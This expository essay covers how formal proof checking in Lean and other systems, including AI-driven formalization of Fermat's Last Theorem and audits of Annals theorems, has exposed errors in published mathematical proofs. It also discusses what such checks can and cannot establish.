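Contributors could start on later parts before anyone had finished the earlier ones. Commelin and Topaz (2023) explain the method in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*. Someone would write down a definition or theorem the project would need, list the properties it should have, and put the placeholder `sorry` where the construction or proof belonged. Everyone else could then use it. For example, some people could rely on condensed abelian groups behaving well algebraically while others were still proving that they did. Lean kept track of what was missing and ruled out circular arguments. When the team later had to extend Ext from single groups to chains of groups, Lean flagged the proofs the change broke, and proofs that used only the listed properties generally still worked.

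Lean also prevents some habits that make papers hard to check. An author may write that something follows "by the proof of" a lemma, because the proof shows more than the lemma states. Once Lean has checked a proof, later proofs can use only the statement of the lemma, so a formalizer has to state and prove the stronger lemma. A formalizer also has to state the assumptions that everyone in a field takes for granted and the small conditions that readers are expected to remember.

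Commelin entered the last line of the proof of Theorem 9.4 at 1:10 a.m. on 29 May 2021. Quanta Magazine reported that Lean had shown Scholze's work to be "100% correct". This overstated the result, because the team had changed some of the statements and proofs and had not yet derived the main theorem. That took another year because Lean still lacked much of the general algebra needed. The team finished on 14 July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022).

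### What the check turned up

Scholze took stock a week after the first milestone in *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a post on the Xena blog that Commelin quotes at length. He reported that the proof in his notes was correct, "up to some usual slight imprecisions". Two of the problems had still worried him:

- One was a subtlety about quotient norms, the sizes that remain after treating some elements as equal. He admitted that "one day I was sweating a little bit". The repair needed only very minor changes to the argument.
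- Another was in a hypothesis of Lemma 9.6, with some related imprecision elsewhere. The team corrected it quickly, but Scholze noted that the proof "walks a fine line" and might have collapsed if the constants had been quite different from what he had claimed.

Neither slip turned out to be serious, but both were the kind he had feared. His doubt was reasonable even though the theorem was right, because he had correctly guessed where his argument was fragile and couldn't tell from the written proof whether it held there.

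Scholze also learned why the proof works. It replaces real numbers with series that have whole-number coefficients, much like decimal expansions, and when he wrote the challenge he didn't understand why this was necessary. The explanation involves convexity. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If p is ½, the size of a pair (x, y) is √|x| + √|y|. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), has size of about 1.41. The points of size at most 1 therefore don't form a convex shape, which makes them hard to work with. The size of a series is a weighted sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, with fixed weights, and sizes of this kind are convex. When the team had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry to prove Gordan's lemma, the result Mehta worked on, Scholze realized that the key step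 of his proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers.

The formalizers also simplified the proof. To compute Ext for a group A, Scholze's notes replace A with a chain of simpler groups called a Breen–Deligne resolution. The proof that such resolutions exist uses homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. When the team listed the properties the argument needed, they found an easier object would do. *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, the Lean community's progress report from the second half of the project, identifies MacLane's Q′-construction as one such object, which the team could formalize directly. Using it required a new lemma: if every Extⁱ(Q′(A), B) is zero, then so is every Extⁱ(A, B). The team knew of no proof in the literature.

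The proof is still only partly understood. In another talk titled *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, January 2023), Commelin still asked what makes the proof work and why it passes through arithmetic. He and Reid Barton were looking for a proof that people could check without a computer, but their approach failed at one estimate. In April 2024, in *Writing the LTE paper*, Commelin (2024) apologized to the contributors because, after several false starts, there was still no account of the project.

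### Testing the definitions

The formal version of the main theorem takes only a few lines, but Commelin and Topaz note that it depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib. Any of these could be wrong. After finishing, the team joked that they might have accidentally defined Ext to always be zero, which would have made the theorem true but worthless. The joke led them to write a folder of examples, which the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains. The folder has five short files, each about one ingredient of the theorem, written for mathematicians with little experience of Lean.

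| Ingredient | What the team proved about it |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | They form an ordered field without gaps, and any other such field is a copy of them. |
| Condensed abelian groups | They satisfy the usual textbook condition, written out in full. |
| Measures | The definition in the theorem agrees with a second one, based on integrating functions. |
| p-Banach spaces | Lengths scale as they should, and a standard space of infinite sequences is an example. |
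| Ext | Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n, and Ext has the "universal" property that singles it out. |

The first Ext test is the usual beginner's exercise. It uses ℤ/n, the group of hours on a clock with n hours. When n = 2, this is the earlier example, in which Ext¹ has two elements, so a definition of Ext that always gave zero would fail the test.

Commelin and Topaz call this abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation, and compare it to the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. The tests vary in strength. The test for the real numbers is conclusive, because only one structure fits the description. The ℤ/n exercise is much weaker, because a definition of Ext that was right for ordinary groups but zero for condensed ones would pass it and still make the main theorem worthless. The universal property rules this out, because the team proved it for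 every setting in which their Ext is defined, including condensed groups. But the universal property relies on another definition from the project's files, so a careful reader has to check that definition too.

Commelin and Topaz think such mistakes are rare in practice, because an honest mathematician who writes a formal proof has a mental picture of the objects and would notice if they behaved strangely. This reassurance depends partly on who wrote the definitions. Commelin and Topaz also mention what "evil" contributors could do, again using the example of an Ext that is always zero.

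### Where the confidence came from

*Breaking the one-mind-barrier* (Commelin, 2022) argues that formalization changes how mathematicians can share work. Contributors don't need to understand the whole proof, because the checker guarantees that their pieces fit together. A traditional proof has to fit in at least one person's head, and the proof formalized in the Liquid Tensor Experiment barely did. Scholze said he had been unable to keep all its objects in his "RAM". Commelin's attempts to understand it on paper "all failed dramatically", and he came to understand it gradually while formalizing it. By June 2021, when asked who understood the proof besides its authors, Scholze could name only the computer and Commelin.

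Commelin and Topaz conclude that readers now have much less to take on trust. Mathematicians have always accepted proofs partly on indirect evidence, such as the apparent strength of the ideas or agreement among experts. With a formal proof, readers need that kind of evidence only for the definitions. Scholze took the opposite view in remarks after the project ended, which Commelin also quotes, calling it "unfeasible to check the definitions" here. He thought a person could more easily see that an argument has enough ideas to give a proof than be certain of every definition in the statement. Commelin and Topaz probably had different readers in mind than Scholze did. Scholze can judge whether a proof about condensed sets has enough ideas, but very few other people can, and many more could work through five short files of examples.

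Scholze's confidence came from the first half of the project. He had watched the team follow his manuscript line by line and catch small slips, and this "radically changed" how sure he was. The second half, which produced the complete formal theorem, added nothing, although he pointed out that he was already at 100% by then. It is hard to say how much of his confidence came from Lean's check of Theorem 9.4 and how much from the careful reading that led up to it. Peter Woit of Columbia University writes in *Various Math Items* that he first took the challenge for a clever plot to get other people to work out the details, with the computer as an excuse. He didn't expect the computer check to succeed, and he concedes that he was wrong. Commelin could not follow the proof on paper, which suggests that a purely human check would have been much harder.

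Scholze also helped throughout the check. He answered questions on the discussion board and, as Commelin told Quanta Magazine, "was always within reach". His help mattered most when something didn't work. A proof assistant can show that a step fails as written, but not whether the theorem is false or the author merely left something out. Referees face the same problem when they find a gap. When the trouble with quotient norms came up, the formalizers could ask Scholze what the argument was supposed to do.

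## Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem by hand and by machine

The Liquid Tensor team could ask Scholze what a doubtful step was for. In 1993 reviewers questioned Andrew Wiles in the same way about his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and one question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. Three decades later, mathematicians at Imperial College London began formalizing a modern version of the repaired proof by hand. They were still working on it in August 2026, when Claude formalized an older version of the proof in 11 days.

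### The gap in the 1993 proof

Wiles presented his proof over three days in Cambridge, ending on 23 June 1993 with the words "I think I'll stop here", according to Plus' *Advent calendar door #12* (2024). The argument starts by supposing that Fermat was wrong, so that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. (Fermat settled n = 4 himself, and otherwise it is enough to consider prime exponents.) The equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) then defines an elliptic curve called the Frey curve.

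Wiles wanted to show that the Frey curve would have to be modular. An elliptic curve is modular if its equation matches a modular form, a highly symmetric function that can be written as a series in powers of q. For example, the curve y² + y = x³ − x² has four solutions when we keep only remainders after division by 3. Mathematicians add one "point at infinity" to make five, and subtracting 5 from 3 + 1 gives −1. A modular form that begins q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ also has −1 as its coefficient at q³. The curve and the form agree in the same way at other primes.

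If the Frey curve is modular, an earlier theorem by Kenneth Ribet implies that there is a second modular form with even more symmetry, of "level 2". No suitable form of level 2 exists, so there is no Frey curve and therefore no counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

The gap was in the proof of modularity. According to Anthropic, several mathematicians had been checking the argument intensively for two months when one of them asked the question that exposed the gap. Wiles worked on it alone, then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realized that an approach he had discarded would work. The encyclopedia article *Richard Taylor (mathematician)* traces this approach to work by Ehud de Shalit, which Wiles saw how to generalize. He and Taylor then had to prove that a certain ring, an algebraic system built from modular forms, was a "complete intersection",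 which roughly means that it can be defined with as few equations as possible. The 129-page proof appeared in May 1995.

The reviewers caught a serious gap before publication. But they spent months checking one of the most famous claims in mathematics, so their success, like the Kepler review, is weak evidence of how well ordinary refereeing works.

### Reducing Fermat to the 1980s

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial who studied under Taylor and writes the Xena blog, started talking about a Lean proof of the theorem in 2017 and has had a grant for it since 2024. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) says that "everyone knows the proof is fine". He mainly wanted to test what Lean could do, to formalize the mathematics of the Langlands program, a large and active part of number theory, and to make the proof something people could explore interactively. He also partly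 wanted to check that the proof was in order, though he told his audience not to take that reason too seriously.

A complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with everything it cites written out, takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages. When Buzzard wrote his proposal in 2023, typical formalization projects covered a few hundred pages at most. He therefore promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, roughly like formalizing the papers by Wiles and Taylor but not their references.

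The project doesn't follow those papers closely. According to Imperial College London, Taylor planned almost the whole route in discussions with Buzzard, and it is a modern variant of the original proof. It uses 21st-century ideas, including some by Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger.

Buzzard spent most of 2025 on a joint project to define a space of automorphic forms, which generalize modular forms, and to prove that it has finite dimension. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so he could have assumed it. He proved it anyway because he wanted the important objects in the proof to be in Mathlib. The formal proof had no placeholders left by April 2026.

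He then wrote out a detailed argument that a precise list of theorems from the 1980s implies Fermat's Last Theorem, and taught it as a lecture course. One large piece, a modularity lifting theorem, was still to come. Nothing in the argument particularly worried him. He next planned to write a blueprint that starts from Fermat's Last Theorem and breaks it into simpler statements. He planned to assume one of these, a theorem that Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s.

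Readers would have to check more in a formal theorem of this kind than in a complete proof. Lean could check that the list implies Fermat's Last Theorem, but not that the items on the list are true. People would have to compare each item, and all the definitions it uses, with the published theorem, because a mistake in either could make an assumption false. With a complete proof, they need to read only the few lines that state Fermat's claim.

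### A misquoted theorem from 1965

By May 2025, the project's unexpected results included "some old mathematics which we've poked holes in", according to the talk summary for *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025). Buzzard had described one of these holes, in the theory of divided powers, on his blog in December 2024.

Many arguments use the expression xⁿ/n!, but some number systems don't allow division by n!. In arithmetic with remainders after division by 3, for instance, 3! is 6, which leaves remainder 0. Divided powers are functions γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on that obey the same rules as xⁿ/n! without requiring any division. One of these rules is

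γₘ(x) · γₙ(x) = C(m + n, m) · γₘ₊ₙ(x),

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of m + n. Ordinary algebra follows the same pattern: x²/2! times x³/3! is 10 times x⁵/5!, and there are 10 ways to choose two things out of five.

Crystalline cohomology, a theory for studying equations in such number systems, is built on divided powers. In *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025) describe the theory as one of the tools behind Wiles's proof. They were formalizing a construction that Norbert Roby published in 1965. It begins with a module M, a collection of objects that can be added together and multiplied by elements of a ring R. For every x in M and every n, Roby introduced a symbol to stand in for xⁿ/n!. The symbols and their rules define an algebra, Γ_R(M).

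Writing down this algebra is easy. It is much harder to show that it has divided powers of its own, because the same element can be written in many ways and all of them have to give the same divided powers.

Roby's proof of this goes wrong in Lemma 8, where he changes the ring from R to another ring S. He had already proved the correct rule for such a change:

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M).

Here ⊗ means extending something so that it can be multiplied by elements of S, and ≅ means the two sides have the same structure. In Lemma 8, Roby misquoted his own theorem and wrote Γ_S(M) on the right. He then used this false rule to carry divided powers from one algebra to the other.

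A small example shows that the misquoted version is false. Let R be the real numbers, and let S and M both be the complex numbers. The symbols for n = 1 form a copy of M. M has two dimensions over the real numbers, so extending its scalars to the complex numbers gives a space with two complex dimensions. On the right, M has only one complex dimension, so the two sides can't have the same structure.

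Antoine Chambert-Loir noticed the error while translating the argument into Lean, according to a news summary quoted by Wheeler (2024), in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*. A valid argument already existed. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched one in the appendix to a book on crystalline cohomology, using the same main idea as Roby:

1. Start with a ring that contains the fractions, where dividing by n! is no problem.
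2. Inside it, find a simpler algebra with whole-number polynomials as coefficients, and show that the divided powers of its elements stay inside it.
3. Obtain the algebra for any R and M from this one by treating some elements as equal, and check that doing so doesn't disturb the divided powers.

The theorem was therefore true, and the repair on paper was quick, but the formal proof took longer. By the end of 2025, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had formalized this argument, but their formalization still relied on another of Roby's results as an axiom because they had not finished formalizing it.

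They note that most people in the field treat these constructions as black boxes, as Scholze feared people would treat the liquid theorem. Roby's slip was also hard to spot because the theorem he cited was correct and his own, so a reader had to compare the quotation with the original. Lean makes that comparison every time a proof uses an earlier theorem, so a formal proof cannot misquote one.

### Eleven days in August

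In April 2026 Buzzard was confident of reducing the proof to results known in the 1980s by 2029, but could not see a path to formalizing the whole proof by then. AI systems had already formalized some impressive results, including a 700-page textbook, but he thought their developers had carefully chosen targets whose definitions were all either in Mathlib or easy to write. Fermat's Last Theorem needs much harder definitions. When he asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, a generalization of modular forms that he needed for his proof, it got the definition wrong, and its third attempt was only "nearly right".

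Buzzard set two challenges for anyone who thought AI would soon formalize the whole theorem. The first was to prove Mazur's theorem, whose published proof is a 150-page paper. The second was to define certain moduli spaces, geometric objects whose points stand for other geometric objects. All known proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem need both.

AI checked mathematics for his own project that July. He had asked two AI models to write an account of finite flat group schemes, another ingredient of his proof, and had read it himself. A company called Logos then began formalizing the account and found a counterexample to one of its claims. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he says the models had described a standard construction wrongly and he had missed the mistake.

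Claude's run began on 7 August. Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed because the AI agents lost track of what the others were doing. This time the agents used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Different agents wrote, reviewed and proved the statements. Humans gave only occasional instructions about priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. By the evening of the fifth day, Claude had proved the case of Mazur's theorem that the argument needs.

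The reviewing agents caught several false statements, though they also made mistakes. On the last day, one of them approved a lemma after reasoning roughly that if r times f equals r times g, then f equals g. This can fail when r times something nonzero is zero. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both give 2. Another agent objected, and the first rechecked its argument and found the mistake. Earlier that day, a reviewer had approved a different false lemma because it had, in words Anthropic quotes, "argued instead of computed" one case. A sound kernel would never have accepted a proof of either lemma, so the reviews mainly saved the agents from wasting effort on false statements.

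At 10 p.m. on 17 August, the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. This was provisional, because the platform had checked each proof separately while assuming the theorems that proof used. The Flyspeck team had faced a similar problem with its 600 sessions. For its recheck, Anthropic had to recompile everything from source, confirm that each proof matched its statement, and make sure no theorem depended on itself.

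The result follows a 1995 account of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. It also builds on human formalizations. Its opening steps follow the Imperial blueprint, and 106 of its files are adapted from that project and from an earlier proof for regular primes, an easier class of exponents. That earlier proof mattered because, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), Claude's main argument works only for primes 17 and above. All smaller odd primes are regular, so the two proofs together cover every case.

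### What Buzzard checked and what he concluded

Buzzard was at a music festival with poor phone reception when Anthropic emailed him the news, and he thought the sender was a crank. Once he had the files, he compiled all 13.4 million lines himself and ran comparator, which accepted the proof.

He thinks the result "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. He was already 99.9% sure the proof was correct, and he says most number theorists were 100% sure. As far as he understands the argument, Claude followed the early literature faithfully and added nothing to it.

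Scholze had wanted to be more than 99.9% sure of his liquid theorem, but he thought nobody else had studied that proof in detail. Reviewers had examined Wiles's proof intensively, and number theorists had spent thirty years working with its ideas. Everyone expected the check to succeed, so success could not change their minds much. A failure that nobody could repair would have been far more informative.

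Buzzard thought the important news was about autoformalization, which is formalization by an AI system. He expects that if AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it will start formalizing new research as it appears and make refereeing much less painful. He also wants to know whether he is right to worry about the Langlands program, where some papers assume results that are "known to the experts". Formalizing those papers would show exactly what they assume.

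Claude went further than Buzzard had promised to, since it did not assume any results from the 1980s. But it did not complete his project. He had also promised to add fundamental objects from modern number theory to Mathlib, and that work continues. Anthropic says most of Claude's code is not in a form Mathlib would accept. Perhaps most importantly, he had promised a document in which people can explore the modern proof. Claude formalized the older proof, and Buzzard doubts that Anthropic will write such a guide to the modern one.

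### The theorems inside the proof

Two days after the announcement, Asher published a comparison of Claude's intermediate results with the papers they came from. He had one AI agent compare selected passages with the Lean code, and a second agent check the first one's report against the passages and the code. Some statements matched closely, while others were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions.

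The word "modular" is a good example. Claude's definition requires a modular form whose coefficients agree with the curve's solution counts, as in the example with remainders after division by 3, but allows exceptions at a few primes. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define the term geometrically. One version of their definition requires a map to the elliptic curve from a modular curve, an object closely related to modular forms. Number theorists know that the two definitions describe the same elliptic curves, but proving this takes deep theorems, and Asher's agents did not find such a proof in the Lean code. So anyone who wants to get the geometric map from Claude's result needs a further theorem.

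Asher found a similar difference at the next stage, where the argument passes to arithmetic modulo p. The paper requires two representations (ways of turning symmetries into matrices) to be the same, while Claude's definition requires only that certain numbers attached to them agree modulo p. Here too, getting from one to the other takes an extra argument, and the comparison does not include a Lean proof of it.

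Claude worked out which published argument it had used only hours after proving the case of Mazur's theorem, when a human reviewer's remark led it to reread its own statements. It concluded that it had followed Mazur's 1977 paper, not the 1978 paper that it thought people usually cite for this step.

Asher found no mathematical error in the papers or the Lean code. AI agents did most of his comparison and looked only at selected results, and they could easily have missed a connecting theorem somewhere in 13 million lines. But the differences he found qualify Buzzard's remark that Claude followed the literature faithfully. Claude seems to have followed it in overall strategy, but not in every statement.

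Some of the narrower results would be useless on their own because Claude stated them only for the Frey curve of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem's proof shows that no such curves exist, so any claim about all of them is automatically true. These results were essential steps in the proof by contradiction, but they don't imply the general theorems that Ribet and Mazur published.

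Suppose a paper uses a lemma L to prove a theorem T, but the formal proof uses a narrower lemma L′ instead. The kernel checks L′ and the step from L′ to T. It doesn't check L, which could be false as published even though T is true. The Kepler project was similar on a larger scale, because the team verified a new proof, which didn't show that the text of the old one was correct.

Buzzard hopes that machines will find the weak points in the Langlands program. Chambert-Loir found Roby's error because he was formalizing Roby's own construction. An AI system that only had to prove Fermat's Last Theorem could have used a different argument and missed the error. To check the literature itself, people will have to ask the system to formalize each lemma as its author published it, and then confirm that the formal statement matches the published one.

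## How often accepted proofs turn out to contain errors

The Kepler, liquid and Fermat theorems all turned out to be true, although each proof needed some repair. Three famous theorems can't show how common such mistakes are. Greiffenhagen mentions that in 1935 Lecat identified 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. He also repeats a former editor's estimate, made "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Neither number is much use unless we know how serious the errors were.

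### Four kinds of error

| Kind | What is wrong | What the repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | The theorem fails in a trivial case that the author didn't have in mind. | A few more words in the statement |
| Fillable gap | A step doesn't follow as written, but experts can supply an argument. | A longer or different proof |
| False lemma | An intermediate result is false, but the theorem is true. | Another route to the theorem |
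| False theorem | The main result is false in cases that matter. | A weaker theorem, or none |

Most gaps that can be filled are unremarkable. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) describes a formalization of results from ordinary journal papers. In a paper by Erdős and Straus, a few inequalities needed minor corrections that affected neither the theorems nor the structure of the proofs. The formalizers also found a slight mistake in a paper by Hančl and Rucki, who suggested a fix by email. *Ax-Prover* (2025) gives a similar example from a proof about matrices. The proof splits the minimum over a set of vectors into the minima over two smaller sets and assumes that these are well defined. That needs an argument, because an empty set has no minimum. The final result was still correct.

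Other gaps are hard to fill. The Morse lemma concerns how far an inefficient path can stray from the shortest one. In a flat plane, walking along two sides of a square is always about 41% longer than taking the diagonal, but the larger the square, the further the corner is from the diagonal. In a hyperbolic space, straying far from the shortest path adds much more length, so a path that is longer than necessary by at most a fixed factor on every stretch must stay within a fixed distance of the shortest path. Shchur's *A quantitative version of the Morse lemma and ideal boundary fixing quasiisometries* (2011) gave an optimal bound on that distance. Sébastien Gouëzel found an error when he tried to formalize the result in Isabelle, and *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) describes the repair as nontrivial.

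The best-known false lemma came from Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist who worked on motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. In his talk *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014), he said that from 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing that a key lemma was false. He found the mistake himself in 1999–2000, while he was lecturing on the material and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. Voevodsky then proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

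That paper had itself been a way to avoid relying on a lemma with a faulty proof, from a groundbreaking 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch. Andrei Suslin soon found the mistake, in the proof of Lemma 1.1, which left almost all of Bloch's claims without support. Bloch's original argument had taken one paragraph, but the replacement took 30 pages, did not become public until 1993, and needed many more years to be accepted.

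Voevodsky also reported that one of his own published theorems was false. In 1989 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof that certain algebraic structures, called ∞-groupoids, could represent all homotopy types, which are shapes considered only up to continuous deformation. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that this could not be true. He had a counterexample but could not point to the faulty step in the proof, so nobody could tell which side had made the mistake. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013. Other researchers stopped using the result, but no one challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov about it.

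A false theorem can also survive in a weaker form. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) introduces an AI system that helps researchers formalize their own papers, and its developers tried it on three of theirs. In one, about estimating the effect of a treatment when some unobserved influence is extreme, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. One of these was a formula that uses the outcomes of treated people to stand in for how everyone would respond to treatment. The system found a counterexample:

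- The influence has a size W, which is at least 1 and occasionally huge. Without treatment, everyone's outcome is 0.
- People who receive the treatment have outcome W.
- The others, if they were treated, would have outcomes with the same overall distribution but in reverse order, so that the largest values of W go with the smallest outcomes.

The two groups look alike overall, as the proposition requires. But when W is extreme, the treatment has a huge effect on half the people and hardly any on the rest. The average effect is 3/4 of the cutoff for "extreme", but the formula gives 3/2 times the cutoff because it uses only the treated half. The authors kept the formula and added several conditions, including one that rules out this example. They also had to weaken a bound on their estimator's error, because with some kinds of noise the error shrinks more slowly than they had claimed.

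### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

Probably the most systematic count so far comes from Buzzard's group at Imperial College. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) looked at all 207 papers the journal published from 2020 to mid-2026, apart from retractions and corrections. They rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean, from 1 (Mathlib already has every definition) to 5 (the definitions alone would be a major research project). Over ten months, they wrote formal statements for 50 of the papers, starting with the easiest, but did not formalize the proofs.

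Team members experienced in Lean reviewed each statement in depth, looking for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and misreadings of the paper. Claude Fable 5 then audited every file, followed by GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and then Claude again. The prompt encouraged the models to test special cases and look for a quick disproof, which would suggest an error in the statement. People checked the models' reports.

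| What the AI audit found | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
| An assumption missing from the paper, without which the printed theorem is false | 7 |
| A mistake in the team's own formal statement | 11 |

Browning and colleagues describe the missing assumptions as mostly trivial. One is in a 2021 paper by Frankston, Kahn, Narayanan and Park on random sets. Suppose you have a finite collection of items and pick each one with probability p. For a given property, the threshold p_c is the value of p at which your selection has a 50% chance of having it. The theorem is that

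p_c ≤ K · q · log ℓ,

where K is a constant and q is a simpler estimate of the threshold. To find ℓ, list the selections that have the property but would lose it if you took away any item, and take the size of the largest.

The theorem as stated fails when there are just two items and the property is containing at least one of them. Either item is enough by itself, so ℓ is 1. The chance of picking at least one is 1 − (1 − p)², which reaches one half when p is about 0.29. But log 1 is 0, so the right-hand side is 0 and the theorem would imply that 0.29 ≤ 0. The theorem needs the assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

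Several other slips are of this type. Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao left out the condition that a set be nonempty, and an inequality by Guth and Maynard can fail when a parameter T equals 1. Bhargava's theorem on van der Waerden's conjecture, about how rarely a random polynomial has unusual symmetries, is false for degree 2. The published list has ten slips in nine papers because it includes two that the human reviewers had caught before the audit. In one of those two, a definition had "least" instead of "greatest".

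The authors and the referees at a top mathematics journal had missed these mistakes, but experts would have known how to read the theorems, and none of the corrections changed the intended meaning. The 11 mistakes in the formal statements are more worrying for anyone who relies on formalization, because specialists had written those statements, other specialists had reviewed them, and more than a fifth were still wrong. The team fixed them all before release, and nobody has found another since.

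The audit covered the theorem statements but not the published proofs. The team also posted its statements as a public challenge, and by 2 October 2026 outside groups, mostly using AI systems, had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50. If the formal statements are right, at least 40 of the theorems are true once corrected. Nobody had yet formally proved the other ten, but that is little evidence of whether they are true. Like Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the submitted proofs don't rule out false lemmas in the papers.

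### A theorem behind MIP* = RE

Finding errors inside a proof requires following it step by step. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a proof of about a hundred pages. AI agents wrote all the Lean code under human supervision, and the work took 63 days.

MIP* = RE is a theorem about a questioner with limited computing power and two powerful provers who might lie. The provers can't communicate, but they share quantum entanglement. By questioning them, the questioner can confirm a "yes" answer to any problem for which some computer program would eventually do so, however long it took. The theorem also refuted Connes' embedding conjecture, a well-known conjecture about operator algebras.

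The published analysis of the low-degree test had a gap that affected four later results, including MIP* = RE, whose proof relied on the test. The researchers then replaced the test with a weaker one, which was enough to recover two of the four, including MIP* = RE. Voevodsky had warned of the "danger of an accumulation of mistakes" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2015), since every proof that relies on a flawed one shares the flaw.

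Lu and colleagues formalized the analysis of the replacement test, which checks whether the provers are answering from a single polynomial in m variables, with degree at most d in each. In a typical round, one prover gives a value at a random point and the other gives a polynomial along a line through that point, and the questioner checks that the two agree. The theorem is that provers who nearly always pass must be using something close to a single polynomial, even if they share entanglement.

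The formalization produced 25 notes on places where the Lean version and the published proof disagreed. In some the fault lay with the formalization. Others led to changes in the mathematics:

- **The theorem's conditions.** The statement includes a sampling parameter k, and the paper requires k ≥ md. Because of a typographical error, this is too weak for a later step, which needs k ≥ 400md. The printed condition also allows k = 0 when d = 0, so the formal theorem requires k to be positive.
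- **Error bounds.** Several intermediate bounds were wrong because of bad arithmetic or a misapplied result.
- **Boundary cases.** The written argument skipped some extreme values, such as m = 1 in the induction.

One of the wrong bounds comes from a step where the proof replaces one measurement by another that is close to it. The paper carries an error of ζ₁ through this step unchanged, although the proposition it cites adds a further term. The formal proof makes a different comparison and gets ζ₁ + 10ζ₁^(1/8), so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 0.1. The final bound was loose enough to absorb the difference, and the theorem's conclusion stands as printed once the two conditions are corrected. The team later proved a much sharper bound.

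The original proof had wrong intermediate bounds and a statement with faulty conditions, but its main claim was right. One of its authors helped check the formal statement and the corrections. Thomas Vidick has since used the library to complete a formal proof of the full MIP* = RE theorem.

### How thoroughly referees check

Few people have studied how mathematicians referee papers. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors in March 2009 and got 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six wanted referees to check all proofs in detail and five wanted them to check some. One of the six, "to be reasonable", was also happy with a referee who checked some.

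The editors thought on average that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness, with 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at mid-level ones. Their answers on how long checking should take ranged from 5 to 80 hours. One editor said that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known. Thirteen editors are too few for precise percentages, and their opinions don't measure how many errors referees catch. But these opinions are consistent with Greiffenhagen's later interviews. So are two other studies he cites, a survey of 54 mathematicians by Mejia-Ramos and Weber and interviews with seven by Andersen, although some of the surveyed mathematicians did check every detail.

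Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agree, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A mathematics conference scored 0.78, while four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science averaged 0.13. Referees can agree simply because they all trust the same author. Löwe and his co-authors later concluded that agreement between referees cannot show whether mathematical knowledge is especially secure.

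According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians want several experts to have gone through a proof before they build on a theorem they haven't checked, and this is sensible because different experts check in different ways. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that mistakes in published papers usually come to light when someone, often the author, tries to use a result. Errors in papers that nobody uses can stay hidden indefinitely. Even in papers that are used, errors can go unnoticed, as when several groups used Voevodsky's 1993 paper for years before he found the false lemma in it.

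### Why there is no overall error rate

Seven of the 50 papers had theorems that were false as printed, but this 14% rate may not hold for published theorems in general because the Imperial team did not choose its papers at random. It formalized 36 of the 40 papers whose theorems were easiest to state and none of the 74 in the two hardest groups. By field, it formalized 8 of 13 papers in combinatorics but only 2 of 29 in partial differential equations. Nobody knows whether theorems that are easy to state have fewer hidden assumptions than the rest, or whether their authors take less care over trivial cases.

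Other collections have stronger biases. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics preprints with 109 known errors by searching for papers whose authors had admitted a mistake when posting a new version. The collection does show how much the damage varies. One author corrected a lemma and reported that the main results were unchanged, while another wrote of the main result that "we do not know whether it is true".

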